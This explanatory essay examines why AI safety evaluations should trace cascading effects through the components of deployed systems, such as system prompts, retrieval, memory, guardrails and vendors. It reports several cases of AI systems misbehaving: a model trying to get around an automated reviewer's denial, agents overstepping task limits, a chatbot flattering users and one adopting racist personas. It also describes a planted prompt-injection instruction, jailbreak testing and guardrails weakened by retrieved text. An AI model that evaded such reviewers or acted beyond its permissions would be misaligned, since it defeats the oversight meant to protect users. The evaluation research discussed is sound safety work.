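# Why AI safety evaluations should account for cascading effects across technical and organisational components

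## How deployed AI systems are assembled and evaluated

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can cause harm, and under what conditions. Developers run these evaluations before releasing a model, and outside researchers and auditors run their own. Much of this work looks at models, the trained programs that produce text, images or predictions. But people mostly use products, which usually combine one or more models with other software, data stores and human staff, often across several companies. Researchers call this network of parts and organisations an algorithmic supply chain.

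Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that evaluators should examine the cascade along such a chain. In a cascade, the parts affect one another through a series of inputs and outputs, and the effects accumulate downstream (later in the chain). Whether they are right depends partly on what the parts are and how much of their joint behaviour evaluators already see.

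### The parts of a customer service chatbot

Suppose a furniture retailer wants a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries and refunds. The chatbot is built around a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that many companies build products on. In this case it is a large language model, which produces text. A developer such as OpenAI trained the model, and that training largely determines what it knows and which requests it refuses. The developer or a separate cloud company hosts the model, providing the machines it runs on. The host may compress the model to make it cheaper to run, which can change some answers.

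The retailer, or a software firm working for it, writes the system prompt. These standing instructions, such as "discuss only the retailer's products" and "never promise a refund", are sent to the model with each customer's message. The same team connects a retrieval database of documents such as the returns policy. Search software selects passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, so that the model can base its answer on current company policy. The retailer controls the documents, but another vendor may well control the search software.

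Guardrails check inputs, outputs or actions and block those they classify as unsafe. The model's developer usually runs some of them, and the retailer can add others, such as a filter that stops the chatbot from giving out other customers' addresses. Memory keeps details from earlier conversations and feeds them into later ones. The firm that built the chatbot decides what the memory stores, but the content comes from the customer, who also controls user settings such as language and tone. The system also includes the people who take over difficult chats, review flagged answers and keep the returns policy up to date. They work for the retailer or a contractor it hires. The retailer is the deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the chatbot into use.

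Neumann and Singh call each of these things a component, meaning any technical or organisational part that shapes what the system does. An application is a system that delivers a complete function to users, like the chatbot as a whole. The same system can be a component to one observer and an application to another. Neumann and Singh give the example of a content moderation service that a company sells over the internet. A buyer who plugs it into a chatbot sees one component, while the company that sells it sees an application with a model, filters on the model's output, queues for human review and customer-specific adjustments.

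A product sold as a single model can also contain several components. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5 for general use with filters for cybersecurity and biology requests, and a request that sets off a filter can go to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Interconnects newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no such fallback. In the remaining sessions, two models and a filter handle the customer's requests.

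*An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia and Zhu, 2024) distinguishes producers, which develop models and other AI technology; providers, which offer products or services based on that technology; deployers; and users. It also includes partners, such as auditors and data suppliers, and the people a system affects, whether or not they use it. One company can hold several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, develops Claude and also runs the consumer product claude.ai, while the furniture retailer is only a deployer.

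### Testing a model, a component or an application

A capability test gives a model a set of tasks under controlled conditions and scores the results. Neumann and Singh surveyed language-model audits and found that audits of foundation models consist mostly of such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document describing the new model's tests and safeguards, includes an example. OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, where the model has to turn each of 41 known security flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, into a working attack. The model gets the source code, a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it. An automatic grader then checks how far the attack got, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses.

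Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that some of these old flaws had appeared in the model's training data, so it built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after that data ended. The success rate on that version was at most 31.5%. Both tests hold the tasks, tools and scoring constant, which makes it possible to compare models. A success establishes that the model has the ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since better tools or more attempts might have produced a success. Neither result shows whether someone using a finished product with its filters switched on could get the same help.

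Tests of a single component vary or probe one part of a system and keep the rest constant. OpenAI tested Auto-review this way. Auto-review is a second model that checks certain commands from an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) before they run outside a restricted area of the computer. The testers edited recorded sessions from OpenAI employees' agents so that some action was no longer allowed, for instance by deleting the sentence in which the user had permitted it. They made thirty cases in each of six categories and measured the share that Auto-review rejected. They also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often it would interfere with ordinary work. Auto-review did somewhat worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action.

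Because the sessions are recordings, the agent in them cannot react to a refusal. OpenAI tested that reaction separately, in runs that start just after Auto-review has denied a request. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, and Astra in none. Each test therefore covers half of an exchange that in real use goes back and forth. A component test can measure how well a part does its job on a given kind of input, but the result may not carry over to another system. Xia and Zhu therefore list generalisability across systems and contexts among the attributes an evaluator should check in a guardrail, along with how far a deployer can customise it and whether it meets the relevant standards.

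An application test examines the outputs of the assembled product, using methods that range from user studies to simulated tasks. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, each with its own cloud computer, browser and connected tools. In one test, OpenAI gave a dot an initial task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, all in the same persistent environment. The limits on what the dot was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user explicitly saying so. OpenAI recorded no severe breaches, but it flagged moderate ones, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, in 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks and 19.7% of those with ten.

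Here the product's configuration and the simulated environment stay constant while the components interact freely. The result is a rate of overstepping for that configuration in that environment, which testing Astra on isolated questions could not have produced. The rate does not show which component was at fault. It may also describe a slightly different system from the one subscribers use, since OpenAI ran some of its dots evaluations without the live product's automated checks.

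### The 2023 framework and its reception

Critics have said for several years that evaluators focus too narrowly on technical parts. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed evaluating AI at three layers. The capability layer covers the system and its technical components, the human interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, and the systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. In their running example, misinformation, a capability test can show that a system produces false statements, but whether people believe them depends on who uses the system and how the product labels its output. Damage to public knowledge also depends on institutions such as fact-checkers. The team, all at Google DeepMind, took the idea from safety engineering, which had moved from checking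 individual parts to studying whole systems.

They also collected the safety evaluations they knew of up to 10 October 2023. Evaluations at the human interaction and systemic layers were rare, several kinds of risk had few evaluations or none, and 75% of all evaluations assessed text output.

The three layers do not correspond to the three kinds of test described above. The capability layer covers training data and filters as well as the model itself, and the other two layers add the context of users and then of society. The framework is therefore less useful for understanding how the parts inside a product interact, which is what most of Neumann and Singh's argument is about.

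Since 2023 the general idea has become widely accepted, at least on paper. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) cites Microsoft's 2025 Frontier Governance Framework and a 2024 paper on Google DeepMind's approach, which both accept that harm arises from AI's interaction with people, society and the environment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the 2023 framework alongside newer work on interactive evaluation and on testing language models in real healthcare settings. Reporting of social impact evaluations has been less consistent. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), the first large-scale analysis of how developers and third parties report them, uses interviews to trace the gaps to organisational obstacles and incentives.

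Developers evaluate the human interaction layer largely by simulating users. OpenAI tests conversations about mental health with simulated users who respond to what the model writes. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, another Claude model followed specifications from policy experts to play users who try to steer a conversation towards harm. Such tests are inexpensive and repeatable, but Anthropic treated one result, on influence campaigns, as inconclusive partly because the targets were simulated people. The systemic layer has received less attention. Anthropic divides its evaluations into seven areas, none of which is dedicated to effects on the economy, institutions or the environment.

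### How far developers test whole systems in 2026

Many of the headline safety figures in the 2026 system cards still come from tests deliberately run without the model's production safeguards. OpenAI runs its main benchmarks of difficult requests this way so that the model's own behaviour has to meet the standard. It also states that its basic jailbreak tests, which use prompts meant to trick a model into helping with something harmful, measure only one layer of protection.

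However, developers have begun to report the effects of adding a component to a system. Anthropic sent harmful requests in seven languages to several models, first with no system prompt and then with the claude.ai system prompt. The table shows the share of responses that did not help with the requested harm.

| Model | No system prompt | claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
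| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Fable 5.1 ranks last in the first column and nearly ties for first in the second, so a choice between it and Opus 5 on this measure would depend on which column the buyer read. Neither column gives the score that either model would get at a company like the furniture retailer, which would write its own system prompt. Both columns also leave out the real-time checks that Anthropic applies in production.

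OpenAI made a similar comparison with its confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when an agent must stop and ask the user for approval. In simulated workplaces, the policy cut the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Nobody could have inferred the policy's benefit for Astra from its benefit for Sol. Astra had much less room to improve, so the smaller drop does not make the policy a worse component.

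Some tests attack the model and its safeguards together. Anthropic gives an automated attacker a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files, and up to 400 calls to the safeguarded Fable 5.1, then checks whether the attacker achieved the goal. OpenAI let four private firms try to break Astra's defences and told them at which stage each attempt was blocked. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. In a test of dots, OpenAI sent 500 simulated emails in each of 100 runs. About a third of the emails were malicious, and it recorded no successful attack. It also simulated Astra's deployment on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, but cautioned that outside use will differ.

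Leading developers now test whole systems as well as bare models, but these systems are mostly their own products. OpenAI lists gaps even in its tests of those products. None of its measurements covers how agents working for the same user in the same software communicate with one another, although its staff had seen agents do this internally.

Outside those products, the safeguards can differ. OpenAI monitors Astra for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions, but not in the Chat Completions API, one of the interfaces other companies use to access the model. For certain requests through another interface, the Responses API, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot link the requests into one history or automatically pause the conversation. Two retailers could therefore build nearly identical chatbots on the same model but have different safeguards.

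A model developer cannot test, before release, the returns policy that a retailer will write next year or the staff who will handle the retailer's complaints. Xia and Zhu observed in 2024 that producers' internal evaluations tend to leave deployers out. *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a paper on testing text-generating systems, argues that safety evaluation will almost certainly require monitoring how deployed systems behave, as well as experiments on test data.

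## What a cascade is and why evaluations would need to examine it

### From middle layers to cascades

The idea first appeared in Neumann and Singh's *Caught in the Cascade*, at a workshop in Yokohama in April 2025. The paper argued that auditors of language models examine the foundation model and the finished application but mostly skip the "middle layers" between them, such as memory, system prompts, knowledge bases and safety filters. Each layer can add to or rewrite a user's message before the model receives it, and the reply may pass through further layers on its way back. When auditors had studied these layers, they had usually done so one at a time. Neumann and Singh focused more on the sequence, because each layer works on the output of earlier ones, so a small early change can become a large one by the end.

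Neumann and Singh's 2026 paper keeps the word "cascade" but mostly drops the idea of layers stacked between a user and a model. A cascade is still a series of inputs and outputs through which components affect one another, but the components can now be anywhere in the supply chain and belong to any organisation in it. They also need not run in a fixed order. For example, if a moderation service flags a post, the post goes to software that handles sanctions, and otherwise to readers. When an AI agent chooses its own tools, the cascade may form only while the task is running.

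Under Neumann and Singh's definition, a cascade can occur while every component does what its builder intended. Engineers usually mean something narrower, a failure that spreads. CIPedia's *Cascading Failure*, an entry in an online glossary of infrastructure terms, records a 2001 definition in which a disruption in one infrastructure makes part of a second one fail, and that failure disrupts the second infrastructure.

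Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, that safety depends on more than the model. They compared looking for a model that nobody can misuse to looking for a computer with no bad uses. Neumann and Singh cite that essay and add a claim about how the parts around a model affect one another.

### The workplace mental health chatbot

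Their main example is a chatbot that a company offers its employees for mental health support. In the 2026 version, the chain runs as follows:

1. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed."
2. A company database supplies the employee's recent messages, which mention project deadlines and late-night work.
3. An AI service, which the company accesses over the internet, checks whether this is a mental health crisis and returns a positive result.
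4. A crisis intervention plan goes to the company server that hosts the chatbot.
5. The server sends the plan and the background to an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The model writes a therapeutic reply to what is now a burnout case.
6. The reply travels back to the employee. By this point the company has a high-priority mental health case and a formal report on file.

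The example is hypothetical. The 2025 version had no formal report, and the escalation came from a safety filter that combined the employee's message history with built-in rules for assessing risk. The newer version gives that judgement to a separate AI service, so the chain crosses an organisational boundary. Neumann and Singh do not say which component files the report or who reads it.

According to *Caught in the Cascade*, a test of the model alone would show how well it recognises emotional distress. In the 2026 chain, however, the model does not need to recognise distress, because the case reaches it with the crisis plan attached. The model could deservedly score well on a test of supportive replies, and the tester would still learn nothing about the report.

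An end-to-end test judges the finished application only by its final output or outcome. It would show the help the chatbot offered, but whether it would reveal the escalation depends on how the tester set it up. A new test account has no late-night messages for the database to supply, so the AI service might well return a negative result. A tester who read only the chat window would miss the report. With a realistic message history and access to the company's records, the tester could find the report, but would not know whether the old messages, the AI service's threshold or the crisis plan caused it.

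The AI service may simply have made a mistake, in which case there is no need for a new concept. An evaluator could check by sending the service the same sentence with and without the message history. If the result is positive both times, the service is too sensitive, and an ordinary component test could catch the problem. If it is positive only with the history, the escalation comes from the combination, and it may be hard to fault either the database or the service. The example as written fits both possibilities.

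It is also unclear whether the outcome is bad. Neumann and Singh acknowledge in a footnote to the 2025 paper that such an escalation may be appropriate and even desirable. Someone who feels overwhelmed after weeks of working late may need help. The example illustrates how a chain can change the meaning of a message, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how often it does harm.

### Component cascades

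The component cascade is the sequence of effects that components have on data, the model's behaviour or the output. Neumann and Singh describe five kinds of effect, which they call transformations. The table applies them to the furniture retailer's chatbot.

| Transformation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentative | Adds information or abilities | Search software adds the returns policy to the model's input |
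| Behavioural | Changes how the model processes information | The system prompt forbids the model to promise refunds |
| User-contextual | Brings in information about the individual user | Memory adds the customer's complaint from last month |
| Restrictive | Removes or blocks part of an input or output | A filter blocks another customer's address |
| Presentational | Changes the format or arrangement | A template cuts the reply to three short lines |

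Even the last kind can change what a customer learns about refunds, for example if a template cuts the sentence "sale items are excluded". The categories also overlap, since the database in the mental health example both adds information and makes the reply personal. The AI service fits none of the five very well because its main effect is to determine what happens next. Neumann and Singh accept that their list is incomplete and that a full audit would also cover things like routing, access controls and limits on how often a customer can call a service.

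Behavioural transformations can be large even when the model stays the same. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) recount how xAI's chatbot, Grok, adopted racist personas in July 2025. The company blamed unauthorised changes to the system prompt. But a deployer cannot count on a prompt to work as written. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions and found contradictory claims about what they can achieve. They warn that treating system prompts as stable controls may give policymakers false assurance. The names of the five transformations therefore describe what a component is for, so an evaluator still has to check what it does.

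The effect of one component can also depend on where it passes its information. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models the same detail about their audience, for example that the reader was a Christian, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. They then asked for descriptions of 50 demographic groups. All six models produced more biased descriptions when the detail was in the system prompt, and the gap was wider for larger models. Facts about a customer could therefore affect a model differently when a memory feature writes them into the system prompt than when the customer mentions them in conversation. The experiment tested only one component, though, and did not follow the bias through a longer chain.

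Components can amplify, dampen or cancel one another's effects. In the mental health example, the old messages and the crisis plan both amplify a mild complaint. When OpenAI's model GPT-4o became too eager to flatter and agree with users, the company updated the system prompt to dampen the problem quickly.

Cancelling often follows from an order of priority among instructions. Developers train many models to prioritise the system prompt over the user's requests, and both over text from tools. *Who Controls the Conversation?* reproduces an example in which a chatbot looks up a basketball score and one of the search results contains a planted instruction to email the user's conversation history to an attacker. The model ignores the instruction and reports the score. Cancelling protects the user in this case, but it can do harm if a higher-priority rule overrides a safety measure that a deployer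 or user has added.

Evaluators may not be able to handle these effects by measuring each one separately and adding them up. Neumann and Singh explain why with a comparison from earlier research on AI supply chains. Some chains resemble a salad, from which a cook can remove one ingredient without changing the rest. Others are more like a blended soup. If the soup tastes wrong, the fault may lie in a combination of ingredients, and nobody can take one out to check. An interaction effect is the part of a combined result that does not come from adding up what each component does alone.

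### Stakeholder cascades

The stakeholder cascade is the same chain described in terms of who controls, can observe and is responsible for each component. If one company built and ran every component of the furniture retailer's chatbot, the component cascade could be identical, but there would be far fewer gaps in knowledge and responsibility.

In the mental health example, the employer presumably runs the database and the server, a vendor runs the AI service, and another developer trained the open-weight model. If the employee objects to the report, the employer can point to the vendor's positive result, and the vendor can point to the messages that the employer supplied. The model's developer can reply that the case arrived with a crisis plan already attached. All three may be right, but the employee still does not know who should withdraw the report or change the system.

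Organisations typically see only the components they manage. *Caught in the Cascade* describes a doctor whose question to a diagnostic tool passes through a privacy filter, software that standardises medical terms and a knowledge base before it reaches a language model. The doctor may not know that any of these exist, although each could alter the question. System prompts can be just as hard to follow. *Position is Power* explains that a model's developer sets the first instructions, and that deployers and outside developers can then add their own without seeing the others'. Users generally don't see any of these instructions.

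### Common causes, copied errors and feedback loops

Cascades are easy to confuse with failures that have a common cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a simulated labour market in which employers screen CVs with either the same language model or different ones. If a shared model misjudges a CV, every employer using that model may reject the applicant, even though no employer's decision influenced another's. These rejections have a common cause, but there may still be a short cascade within each company as the error passes from the model to the hiring decision.

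Car engineers treat cascading failures and common cause failures as mutually exclusive. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* reproduces the definitions from the car industry's functional safety standard. In a cascading failure, one element fails and causes another to fail. In a common cause failure, two or more elements fail because of a single event or root cause. A designer can stop a cascade by breaking the link between two components, but this doesn't help if both depend on the same faulty part. The IEC, which publishes international electrical standards, notes that common causes make backups less effective.

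A filter built on the same model as the chatbot it protects is a borderline case of a cascade. Suppose the chatbot gives a harmful answer to 10% of hostile requests, and the filter misses 10% of the harmful answers in its own test. If the two err independently, a harmful answer gets through for 1% of hostile requests. If the filter has the same blind spots as the chatbot and misses all its harmful answers, the figure is 10%. Buying the filter from another company may not make the errors independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

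The shared blind spot is a common cause, since the filter would have missed the same text from any source. But the filter takes the chatbot's output as its input, and together they offer less protection than an evaluator would expect from their separate scores. Neumann and Singh's definition therefore includes the case, although an engineer using the car standard would probably classify it as a common cause. An evaluator who looked only for effects passing from one component to the next could miss why the filter failed.

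Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether simultaneous outages are a cascade. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down on the morning of 3 September. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, the providers identified no common cause, so the overlap may have been a coincidence or the result of an unnoticed shared dependency. It would have been a cascade if, for example, users leaving one service had overloaded the next.

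An error can also pass along a chain unchanged, as when the retailer's returns policy contains a wrong telephone number and the chatbot repeats it. Anyone who checks the policy will find the mistake, so there is little need to study how the components interact.

The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is a harder case. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two papers from the 1950s. The software used to digitise them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase turned up again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Snoswell and colleagues then gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete. Two early models, GPT-2 and BERT, did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 consistently did,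 and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models most likely picked it up from CommonCrawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use for training.

Although the wording stayed the same throughout, training amplified the error by turning a rare mistake into a phrase that a widely used model would write fluently and repeatedly. That step therefore belongs in a cascade, while the copying of the scanned text does not. By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers, but Snoswell and colleagues did not establish how many of their authors had got it from a language model.

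In a feedback loop, a downstream result returns upstream and affects what happens next. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, 2023) gives the example of a prediction system that keeps sending police to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the actual level of crime. Officers tend to record more crime where they patrol more, and those records can raise the next prediction. Pagan found that loops can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce bias. Neumann and Singh list feedback loops among the interactions that audits should capture, so for them a loop is one form of cascade.

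The mental health chatbot would become a borderline case if its database stored the crisis label. If the employee wrote "busy day today" two weeks later, the database would supply the label, the AI service might return another positive result, and the database would store that result too. Each conversation is a one-way cascade, but over several weeks they form a loop. The definition covers both, which adds to the worry that it is too broad. The difference matters to evaluators because a test that starts every conversation with an empty database would never find the loop.

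### The argument in five premises

Neumann and Singh do not number the steps of their argument, but it amounts to this:

1. The behaviour of a deployed AI system comes from components that interact.
2. Components that are acceptable separately can combine badly.
3. Effects can change as they pass along the chain.
4. End-to-end tests do not cover all of these effects and often cannot explain the ones they catch.
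5. No party normally sees the whole chain.

They conclude that evaluations should examine the chain as well as the model and the finished application.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and Anthropic's refusal scores with and without the claude.ai system prompt are already an example of it. The second and third rule out the easier alternative of testing every component separately and combining the results, and they only need to be true in some cases that matter to do so. Neumann and Singh sometimes make stronger claims, which the argument doesn't need and which make it easier to dispute. They write that all supply chains contain interactions of the soup kind, although earlier in the same paper they allow that some chains are more like a salad. They also call unintended failures inevitable once components interact in ways that no single party can observe.

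The argument depends much more on the fourth premise. If end-to-end tests caught every dangerous effect, a company could test its product thoroughly and ignore what happens inside it. The two halves of the premise support different practices. If these tests miss some dangerous effects, evaluators have to examine the chain to find them. If the tests catch the effects but don't show what caused them, examining the chain is mainly useful for making repairs and deciding who is responsible, so evaluators could wait until a test had failed.

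The fifth premise is why the problem is unlikely to go away on its own. A company that could see every component might trace such effects during ordinary maintenance, but when several companies each see only part of the system, someone has to arrange for them to share what they know.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion holds only if the effects are common or serious enough to justify the effort of looking for them. Neumann and Singh do not estimate how common or serious they are. They call for a "paradigm shift" in auditing, but their proposal is more modest than that phrase suggests, since they want cascade evaluations to complement model tests, not replace them. They report no experiment of their own and rely on a brief survey of existing audits, the invented chatbot and other researchers' work, including evidence that performance declines along chains of small AI models.

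## Why acceptable components can form an unsafe system

Neumann and Singh's second premise, that acceptable components can combine badly, is much older than AI. Safety engineers reached a similar conclusion by studying accidents in power stations, aircraft and spacecraft. Whether the premise holds for AI depends partly on what "acceptable" means. A component might meet its specification, pass a test or have a mathematical guarantee, and a guarantee is much harder to undermine than a test score.

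### Safety as an emergent property

In safety engineering, a loss is a harm that designers want to avoid, and a hazard is a system state that can lead to one. Two trains heading towards each other on one track are a hazard, and their collision is a loss. The hazard is easy to describe for the railway as a whole, but an inspector who examined each engine and brake separately would have no reason to mention it. This is roughly what safety engineers mean when they call safety an emergent property. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) defines an emergent property as one that is simple to describe for the whole system but needlessly complicated, or hard to express, in terms of the parts.

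Kroll and colleagues apply lessons from industrial disasters to AI. They draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that failure can be "normal", meaning that the system's design already allows it and it happens when correctly working parts interact in a way nobody foresaw. They also follow the engineer Nancy Leveson in looking for causes in the structure of the whole system, including how people manage and operate it. On this view, an accident can happen without a broken part, because a specification describes what a part should do under the conditions its author expected, and other parts can create different conditions.

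The Boeing 737 MAX is one example. A new subsystem had performed well in a military tanker, and Boeing argued to regulators that this was sufficient evidence of its safety. The version in the 737 MAX had important differences, which nobody had explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. The tanker's record did not show how the changed subsystem would perform in a different aircraft.

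In Kroll and colleagues' account of Chernobyl, operators told investigators that they had followed the safety procedures, and the investigation found no broken component that explained the disaster. Engineers had made seemingly minor changes to the control rods and kept poor records of them. The example is open to dispute, since Kroll and colleagues also write that the Soviet nuclear industry ignored design flaws, and a part that matches its specification is hard to call acceptable if it is badly designed.

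One could blame almost any accident on a component's specification, but calling it a specification failure rather than a system failure makes little practical difference, because writing a better specification would have required knowledge about the system. The designer of a control rod, for example, would have had to know how the operators would run the reactor.

Organisations often estimate the risk of an accident by multiplying the failure probabilities of individual components, a practice that Perrow criticised. Even when components fail independently, this estimate leaves out accidents in which every component works as specified. Conversely, some "high-reliability organisations" keep a strong safety record with unreliable equipment because staff cross-check one another's work and treat small irregularities as warnings.

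Kroll and colleagues compare a model's benchmark scores for bias, alignment or robustness to the reliability figures for a machine part. They argue that such scores are necessary but not enough to establish that a deployed system is safe. Their evidence comes from historical cases in which something went badly wrong, so it can show that sound parts sometimes form an unsafe system, but not how often. The comparison with AI is also limited because a nuclear reactor differs from a chatbot in obvious ways.

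### A minimal proof

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves, with only three capabilities, that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. One agent holds capability A, another holds capability B, and a forbidden result F requires both. Neither agent can produce F alone, so each passes a check of what it can do, but in the same system they can produce it together. At the furniture retailer, for example, one agent might be able to read customers' addresses but not send anything outside the company. Another might be able to email anyone but have no access to customer data. If the two can exchange messages, the addresses can leak.

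Spera describes a system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules, such as "A and B together give F". The closure of a set, written cl, is everything that the system can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. In the example:

- cl({A}) = {A}
- cl({B}) = {B}
- cl({A, B}) = {A, B, F}

Suppose one agent has capability A, another has capability B, and A and B together give a forbidden capability F. A set of capabilities is safe if nothing forbidden can be reached from it, so {A} and {B are each safe but their union is not. If every rule had a single input, such as "A gives F", combining safe agents would always be safe. Any path to F would start from a capability that one of the agents already held, and that agent would have failed its own check.

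Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old. The same structure appears in Horn clauses, a type of if-then rule in logic, and in Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes that run at the same time. Security researchers have known for decades that an attacker can combine harmless-looking permissions. Spera also has a commercial interest, because he works for Minerva CQ and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods. The proof is short enough for anyone to check, so the patent matters more when judging his broader claims about how useful the methods are.

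The proof shows that checking agents one at a time is not enough to establish that their combination is safe, but the combination itself can still be checked. If all the rules are written down, a computer can work out the closure in time proportional to the size of the rule list, though nobody has the complete list for a real product.

Spera's model also leaves out components that restrict what a system can do. It assumes that an extra capability can only increase what a system can do. This implies that removing a capability from a safe system always leaves a safe system, which is false of a chatbot that loses its guardrail.

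To find out how often real tasks have this structure, Spera examined 900 recorded tasks in which AI agents used several tools, and found that 42.6% included a step that required more than one earlier capability at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless, such as when a travel agent needs both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. The figure suggests that dangerous combinations could occur in many places, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

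### Measuring an interaction

Spera's forbidden result is either reachable or not, but language models usually fail only some of the time, so an evaluator has to compare rates. Suppose the furniture retailer is considering adding memory and retrieval to its chatbot, and tests all four combinations on the same requests. The table gives invented rates of unsafe output.

| | No retrieval | Retrieval |
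|---|---|---|
| No memory | 2% | 3% |
| Memory | 3% | 12% |

Call the rate Y and give it one digit for each component, 1 if the component is present and 0 if it is absent. The interaction effect is:

Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00

The baseline is 2%, and each component alone raises it to 3%. Adding their separate effects gives an expected 4% for the full system, but the actual figure is 12%. The other 8 percentage points (12 − 3 − 3 + 2) appear only when both components are present.

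A system can be unsafe even if its components don't interact. If the retailer tolerates a rate of at most 3.5%, both components pass separately, but the pair would fail at 4% even if their effects only added up. An interaction can also be harmless. OpenAI's confirmation policy helped GPT-5.6 Sol much more than Astra, which amounts to an interaction of 10.4 points between the policy and the choice of model, yet Astra with the policy was the safest of the four versions. The separate reductions from switching to Astra and from adding the policy to Sol sum to 26.2 points. This is more than Sol's original rate of 18.8%, so the two improvements had to overlap.

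The result also depends on how the evaluator expects the effects to combine if the components don't interact. Suppose each component alone triples the unsafe rate, from 2% to 6%, and the two together produce 18%. The formula, which assumes the effects add, again gives an interaction of 8 points. Someone who expected the effects to multiply would have predicted 18% and would see no interaction. When deciding whether to launch the chatbot, the 18% rate matters more than which assumption is right.

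Interactions are also harder to measure than single rates, because the formula combines the random error of four measurements. With 100 test runs for each version in the table, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 points either way, as large as the effect. With 1,000 runs for each version, it would be under 3 points.

### Guardrails that do worse than their test scores

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens to a guardrail when retrieval adds text to its input. The guardrails were five language models: three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. The study took 6,795 harmful queries from seven existing benchmarks and used a search program to find five relevant Wikipedia passages for each. Every guardrail judged each query alone and then again with the passages attached. The passages were harmless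 and did not change what the user was asking for, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

Adding the passages changed 10.9% of the guardrails' verdicts on average, and between 3% and 24% for individual guardrails. Of these changes, 72% were for the worse, meaning that a guardrail flagged the query on its own but let it through with the passages. When the guardrails judged answers written by eight language models, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The researchers checked a sample of 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse. A single passage was enough to cause much of the disruption, and randomly chosen passages often caused it too.

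The effect was mostly beneficial on 1,569 safe queries from benchmarks that measure overblocking. About 14% of the verdicts on these queries changed, and about two-thirds of the changes were corrections. She et al. suggest that harmless reference text makes guardrails more likely to return a verdict of "safe", which improves accuracy on safe queries but reduces it on harmful ones. Instructing the guardrails to ignore the passages helped little. It reduced the number of changed verdicts on queries for three of the five guardrails, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse.

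Developers should test guardrails with retrieved passages attached, but only someone who knows that the guardrail will come after the search software would think to do so. The retailer could also put the guardrail before the search. The passages would then not affect its verdicts on customers' queries, but the guardrail could not check the passages for planted instructions.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) compared a guardrail's score on single actions with its effect on whole tasks performed by computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by clicking and typing. For the single-action test, people labelled 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best guardrail, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, chose the correct label 79.9% of the time.

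For the other test, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan created 45 tasks by adding a trap to the environment of ordinary tasks that the agent could already complete. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, but the browser history also contains other sites that the agent should leave alone. They counted a run as an unsafe completion if the agent did what the user asked but broke one of the added constraints.

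| | Safe completion | Unsafe completion | Stopped by guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 28 tasks (62.2%) | 17 tasks (37.8%) | – |
| Agent with guardrail | 28 tasks (62.2%) | 15 tasks (33.3%) | 2 tasks (4.4%) |

The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had succeeded without it. With so few tasks, this small improvement could be due to chance.

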